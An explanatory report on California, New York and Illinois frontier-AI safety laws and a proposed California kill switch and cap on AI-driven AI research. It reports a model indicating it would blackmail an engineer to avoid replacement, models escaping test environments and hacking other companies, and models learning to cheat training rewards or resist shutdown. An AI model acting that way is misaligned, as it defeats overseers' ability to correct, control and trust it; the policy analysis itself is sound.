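# State regulation of frontier AI developers: worker protections, independent audits, whistleblower protections and 72-hour incident reporting

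## What frontier AI laws regulate and how the state laws came about

Frontier AI laws impose duties on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, with wording so similar that whole paragraphs match word for word. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force, having taken effect on January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has not passed a similar law.

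All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies the laws govern. Critics dispute whether a count of operations identifies the dangerous models.

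Large developers have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses in-house. The company, rather than the state, sets the danger thresholds. A company that departs from its own framework violates the law, and the state can seek a fine.

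A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Smaller developers must also report serious incidents, but in all three laws the civil penalties for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers.

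### The harms the laws address

The statutes aim at what they term catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California definition, which New York and Illinois copied. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

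1. gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere does not count, and neither does lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

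The definition excludes most of the common complaints about AI, such as deepfakes, biased decisions and lost jobs. None of the three laws includes worker protections, meaning rules for people in any industry whose jobs or working conditions AI affects. Two of them include whistleblower protections, but these cover only a developer's staff who report dangers or violations.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives three examples as evidence for harms on this scale. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students tested whether chatbots could help untrained people make a pandemic pathogen, and within an hour they had four candidates and instructions for producing them. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential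 chemical warfare agents. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was led to expect that it would be replaced, and it indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. The committee acknowledged that the evidence on deceptive or rogue AI was still small, though growing, and that experts disagreed about it. The chemical weapons example also fits the laws poorly, because no frontier statute would cover a specialized drug-design system, which is not a general-purpose model.

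### Disclosure, audit and intervention

A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public or the state things such as the results of its safety tests or the fact that something went wrong. An audit duty requires it to let an outsider review internal documents and report whether the company's account is accurate and whether it followed its rules. A power to intervene lets an official or a court forbid a release, order a change or require a shutdown, which an auditor cannot do.

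All three state laws require disclosure, but only Illinois's requires audits. None lets an official hold back a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers corporate identity, ownership and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

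Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, and the legislature passed it in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2026. It would also have barred the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, which the law firm Pillsbury summarizes as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation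 to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A new state board would have set auditing standards, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.

According to the Assembly committee, a developer whose model did serious harm could have faced a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a $100 million model, the lowest cost the bill covered, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

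Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule based on model size could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might well be warranted while Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence.

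After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. It published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025, after public comment on a March draft (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models and that lawmakers should make that knowledge public. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer. The group suggested combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It also advised lawmakers to keep a way of changing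 both the metric used for thresholds and the number.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned much of this into law, but amendments made to answer opponents removed many of its verification requirements. The Assembly committee listed the changes in September 2025. The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Risk assessments of models in internal use, originally meant for publication, became confidential filings with the state. The attorney general would no longer have the power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the Department of Technology would make yearly recommendations to the legislature.

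SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. By July 2025, SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could, according to an earlier analysis from the same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version of SB 53 dropped the disclosure requirement as well.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fairly describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law, which makes it harder to accept the reasons in the veto message as Newsom's real ones. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, but it still sorts models by computing operations, the feature Newsom had criticized most sharply, and still does not account for where a model is used. In a signing statement quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's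 *California’s SB 53*, Newsom recommended the law as a blueprint for other states.

### New York and Illinois

New York signed a tougher law before adopting the blueprint. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek an injunction.

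On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced all of this with California's scheme. The amended text has no release ban or injunction, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, 2026). It keeps the first version's 72-hour reporting window, while California allows 15 days. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services with authority to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office may consider new reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature. Neither the California nor the Illinois law gives an agency comparable power, so New York's duties are the most likely to grow.

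Illinois's law, SB 315, includes the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, after it passed the state House unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The Daily Herald quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as following the same template as the other two, with audits as the most notable addition.

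The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 1, 2028, two years earlier than the early drafts of SB 53 would have. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports, a narrower task than checking whether a model is safe. The Illinois drafters took the 72-hour window for reporting incidents, the disclosure statement and the scale of fines from New York. They took the whistleblower rules from California and added an amendment to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

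Connecticut has also enacted a law that affects frontier developers, but it is narrower than these three. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, did not become law.

### The three laws compared

The entries below follow the text of each statute as last amended.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
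|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | In force since January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Framework duty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, who must describe their practices "in detail" | Large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| Reporting window | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
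| Audit duty | None | None | Yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Ban on retaliation against staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None | As in California, plus protection for any employee who discloses a violation in good faith |
| Enforcer | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports | Attorney General, who also receives incident reports along with the state emergency management agency |
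| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for companies with higher revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the amounts are much smaller than those in SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act.

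Two of these entries differ from widely used summaries. The New York act has no whistleblower section, but Mondaq lists whistleblower protections among the obligations in all three laws, and METR's comparison treats New York's obligations as the same as California's apart from a more detailed framework and faster incident reporting. The New York act's legislative findings follow California's almost sentence by sentence but omit the one that describes whistleblower protections as a key tool for transparency. Any protection for whistleblowers in New York comes from general employment law.

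Sources also disagree about when some of Illinois's requirements begin. The statute delays only the framework and the audit until 2028. It sets no later date for transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower rules, so these begin when the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also gives that date, but the National Law Review gives 2028. In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarize assessments made under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require it to have one. This may matter little in practice, because California and New York will by then require a framework from the same companies.

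## The case for company disclosure backed by state oversight

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify." Companies choose and publish their own safety practices, and the state checks whether their claims are true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made this argument on behalf of Newsom's working group. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) restated it for the Carnegie Endowment as guidance on carrying out the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first report and helped write the second, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the second, has joined OpenAI. The law covers both companies.

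Developers know their own models best, so a legislature that wrote detailed technical rules without their help would probably write bad ones. But companies can have reasons to hide what they know. Bommasani and colleagues recount that ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. They argue that outside assessment of the industry's research could have helped policymakers make better decisions.

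AI also changes faster than legislation. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The early internet shows the risk of waiting. Researchers had warned about its weak security years before 1988, when a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial system, the flaws were too deeply built in to remove easily.

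Disclosure offers a way out of the dilemma because it commits the state to little and produces evidence for later rules. Such evidence was scarce. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects. The argument appeals to people with different politics. Brookings presents California's path as a way to build an evidence base without halting the technology's development, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

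Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must check what companies claim. SB 53 therefore has to deliver verification as well as disclosure to do what its supporters want.

### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

Under the text in AGORA, a large developer's frontier AI framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
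2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the test results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
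8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that its own staff carry out all of this;
10. managing risks from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a company must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not specify how often it must use them. A stricter July draft required "specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the company's risk assessments (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

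The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, even if the change lowers its standards.

A developer must publish its transparency report no later than the day it releases the model. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include this in a system card, the technical report that companies already usually publish with a new model. The final law omits two requirements from the July draft, which would have made developers disclose how much time and access outside testers had and explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger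 cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The statute requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but it does not require the office to review these summaries or give it the power to demand the tests behind them. Verification is therefore weakest for the models that outsiders can see least. The office was also slow to start, and early in 2026 it had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details on its website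 instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

The penalty for breaking a framework depends on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A watchdog group or rival company can complain about a violation but can't sue under this law.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI came to support these laws

The law mostly required Anthropic to do what it already did. In a December 2025 post, the company said it had published a safety policy since 2023 and released detailed system cards with its new models. It liked the law's flexibility and its exemptions for smaller companies. It also argued that a legal duty would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments "as competition intensifies". Such a duty would clearly benefit a company that intended to keep its commitments anyway, because it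 would bind rivals too. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for federal lawmakers to agree on one.

OpenAI took longer to support state regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and warned Newsom in a public letter that startups often can't absorb compliance costs that large firms can. By the following summer, OpenAI had endorsed the stricter Illinois bill. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the three states were starting to create "a de facto national framework". In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal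 framework built on the state laws, which the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism". Similar state laws are easier to comply with than conflicting ones, and they give Congress a template that OpenAI can already meet, which probably explains much of the change.

In August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet tougher cybersecurity requirements. A month earlier, two of its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that they might also be necessary. His concern doesn't fit the present law very well, since startups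 with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from its main duties, but it would fit better if California extended the new rules to smaller companies.

### The first year of SB 53

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

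The index's panel of seven experts was more critical of the content of the five companies' safety frameworks, with grades ranging from B- for Anthropic down to D for xAI. The panel found that the documents had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who makes decisions. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release, and OpenAI's leadership could overrule the company's safety advisory group. The panel was not neutral about regulation, since one member founded Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, but anyone can check these criticisms against the published frameworks.

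The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

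OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and had included its own interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

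The dispute exposes a weakness in the law regardless of who was right about the wording, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already warned that the law left unclear what counts as a violation. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

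On May 28, 2026, OpenAI separated its legal obligations from its wider safety policy by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The policy at issue in February remains in use and includes practices that go beyond the law, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic also has one framework for compliance and a separate policy that it describes as voluntary. A company that breaks only its voluntary policy has probably not broken its SB 53 framework, though it could still face a penalty for lying about how it manages catastrophic risk. This weakens Anthropic's argument that the law prevents companies from quietly retreating from their commitments, because the more ambitious commitments may be in the document that the state can't enforce.

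Companies have made some retreats fairly quietly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety policies, commitment by commitment. For 64 percent of material changes, the company's own explanation would not have told a reader what had changed. Companies did not mention 30 percent of material changes at all, and for the rest of the 64 percent they mentioned only the general kind of commitment involved. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to announce a weakening than a strengthening. Zhu used AI models to help classify the changes, and no second person repeated the work. The models' classifications often differed on whether an announcement was full or partial, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

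SB 53 doesn't seem to have made companies announce changes more clearly. Companies failed to clearly announce 60 percent of the changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent in those completed afterwards. There were too few revisions to show that the law had no effect, and one of the later ones was to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the law doesn't govern. Excluding that revision still gives 67 percent on Zhu's counts. Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI made 44 material changes to its policy, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and it published no explanation. If that policy is its framework under SB 53, the law required a justification within 30 days.

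### Whether companies should set their own standard

Critics object that SB 53 lets companies write the standard the state judges them by. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

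The law's incentives are a bigger problem than its gaps. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework, but not for having a weak one. A cautious company lawyer will therefore prefer vague commitments, which are harder for the Attorney General to enforce. Companies have already been removing numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind once set a danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. A later version, as Zhu notes, refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Companies were loosening their policies before the law took effect, so it can't be the whole cause, but it gives them another reason to continue.

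Defenders of the law can reply that no better standard exists yet. Bommasani and colleagues point out that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet, so a threshold fixed in statute could easily be the wrong one. Publication also lets outsiders find faults that officials miss. The Midas Project's complaint, the index's grades and the study of revisions all depended on public documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators could use the developer's written statements against it if they later proved false.

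This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but not for relying on it alone. A written record deters lying only if someone eventually discovers the truth, and the public never sees the record for models used in-house. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Singer and colleagues accept that further measures should follow SB 53. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

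Two less burdensome changes would keep the law's basic design. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers could publish redacted versions of their confidential reports on in-house models. Zhu proposes that they list every material change to a framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Both changes would make it easier to notice when a company alters its promises, but someone outside the company would still have to examine its safety tests to find out whether they are any good.

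## The case for mandatory outside checks and emergency powers

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that the state write minimum safety standards for AI companies, rather than leave the standards to them, and license outside verifiers to check compliance. In an emergency the state could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, and it could limit the computing power that a company devotes to having AI develop AI. The report has no legal force, so the legislature would have to enact these measures.

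### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom commissioned the report on September 18, 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gave as reasons that people had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI products, and that AI agents had broken through their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

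Under the order, the agency had until November 16 to assess whether at least four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

1. placing independent verification organizations inside the labs of large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits;
2. having outsiders verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works;
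4. adding loss-of-control events to the critical safety incidents that companies must report.

Some of this came from the vetoed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws on AI auditors that do not require any developer to be audited.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four outside experts who advised the agency, which also consulted the Office of Emergency Services. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI. Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, studies the governance of new technology. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study was acting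 director of the White House science office. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House chief digital officer.

The agency went further than Newsom had asked. The order contained nothing about limiting AI-driven research, and it would have let verifiers decide which standards were adequate, whereas the agency wants the state to set them.

### State standards and licensed verifiers

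California has no rule on how safe a frontier model must be before release (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The agency proposes binding minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that would refer to national and international ones. Newsom's office says they would bind all AI companies. But Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, describes them as rules for large frontier developers, as does UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The narrower scope is more likely, because the verifiers would oversee those companies.

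Independent verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and have enough access to the models to run them continuously. They would give the state their unredacted findings, whereas under SB 53 the state gets a summary the company writes. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the verifiers and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The agency suggested that state officials might assign verifiers to companies, but it left the legislature to decide who chooses and pays them.

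This oversight would cover training and development as well as release. A check only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

According to Wiblin, developers would also have the burden of proving that they comply. If a developer could not, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay SB 53's fines, but it would find it very hard to stop developing models.

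The agency also recommended cutting the reporting window for most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Its report covered only catastrophic risk, not job losses, discrimination or harm to children. The experts who worked on it argue that a system of trained, credentialed auditors would later make it easier to test for those harms too, according to CalMatters.

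### How an emergency shutdown would work

Each developer would first have to prepare a plan for stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access to a model, and coordinate it with the cloud providers whose computers run the model, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. It would also have to look for ways the plan could fail. Wiblin gives three examples: the model resists, it copies its weights to other machines, or an outsider gets into the shutdown controls. An independent verification organization would check the results.

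State officials could step in if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, adds the condition that the developer cannot or will not contain the danger. If the company can no longer stop its own model, ordering it to do so achieves little, so the arrangements with cloud providers may matter more than the order.

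A shutdown order would take effect immediately and stay in effect while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which might mean disabling a model's agents and leaving the rest of the service running. They would have to lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

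The new plan would let officials act before a court reviews their decision, whereas SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to go to court first. Officials could also order corrective action, according to Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, whose comments appear in the Governor of California's collection of endorsements, *What they are saying* (2026).

### Limits on using AI to develop AI

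Newsom's office defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Under the plan, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. Newsom's office and Wiblin both describe a power to impose a cap, which the state might never use, although Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the report for "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT".

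The worry is that people will stop understanding what their own systems are doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Humans would then resemble a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations of its work. Kokotajlo expects automated research to involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

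Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also worries about how developers train these systems. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that training rewards high scores, so models learn to cheat to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If AI research speeds up before anyone solves this, each generation of models could help build a more capable one with the same fault. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and oversight to stop when it matters.

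### Why supporters think disclosure is not enough

A company that assesses its own model has a financial interest in the result. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, said in response to the report that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Moses argues that AI companies' internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important facts, such as models that have gone rogue. A verifier inside the company could spot such gaps much sooner than an outsider reading its published documents.

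Disclosure also does nothing to contain a model that has already escaped. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, but even if he wins, the judgment will come long after the attacks. Newsom's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Supporters can argue against waiting for more evidence because a sudden jump in capabilities could leave no time to legislate after the next warning.

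Anthropic and OpenAI accept part of the argument. According to Wiblin, their chief executives have both called for outside evaluators with broad access inside every frontier company. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation, but its remarks to CalMatters did not endorse a shutdown power or a cap on AI-driven research.

Similar ideas have support outside California. On the day Newsom released the report, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies gaps in the United Kingdom's own rules, including on independent verification, controls on training and a "power to stop". In September, the civil society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect had used the UN General Assembly to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement (*Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026).

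The evidence is better for the shutdown power than for the cap. Models have already escaped and attacked other companies, and a state that can close a dangerous factory has an obvious reason to want the same power over a dangerous model. The case for the cap depends on forecasts of what automated research will do, and informed people disagree about those. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that AI is moving rapidly toward automating AI research, but find it less clear how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

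### Mistakes, staffing and relocation

Officials could shut down a model that was not dangerous. A frontier model may run inside thousands of businesses, and a court that lifts a mistaken order after a week cannot undo the disruption to them. The requirements for compelling evidence and the least restrictive measure reduce this risk, but officials who wait for compelling evidence may act too late. According to Al Bayan, the agency also accepts that a model already running on independent servers is hard to disable. The power would therefore work best on models that remain under their developer's control, including those still in training.

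Staffing is a more serious problem. Wiblin, who wants the plan to go further, admits that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth. State agencies would need their own experts to write the standards, license the verifiers and judge within hours whether a threat is real. The Office of Emergency Services was slow to set up even its system for receiving incident reports. Supporters reply that California should start hiring now and pay for it in the next budget. That would work only if enough experts exist and are willing to work for the state, which has to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

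A developer might also leave California to avoid the rules. Wiblin replies that companies could not move all their researchers in a few months, and that the rules could, within limits, apply to anyone doing business in the state. The first reply works only if the danger is close, since a company could move if it had several years. The second is stronger, because few large developers would give up Californian customers. But while California has a clear interest in regulating models that Californians use, it would have more trouble justifying a limit on research in a Texas data center, and companies would probably challenge such a limit in court.

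The cap has its own problems. Fist and colleagues would first specify the point at which automated research becomes a severe risk, and only then push companies to move resources toward safer work. California's version, as Wiblin describes it, would let the state judge when the risk has become unacceptable. Setting a threshold in advance would give companies fair warning and make the power harder to abuse, but nobody yet knows where to set it. Fist and colleagues also warn against rules that disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. A Californian cap could do this if rivals elsewhere kept automating.

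Companies could also evade a cap by relabeling research, so the law would need a definition of AI research that anticipates this. A cap on the share of computing power used for automated research also does not limit the total amount used. With a 10 percent cap, a company that doubled its computing power could double its automated research and still comply. The quarterly reports are much easier to defend, since they would be useful even if the state never imposed a cap.

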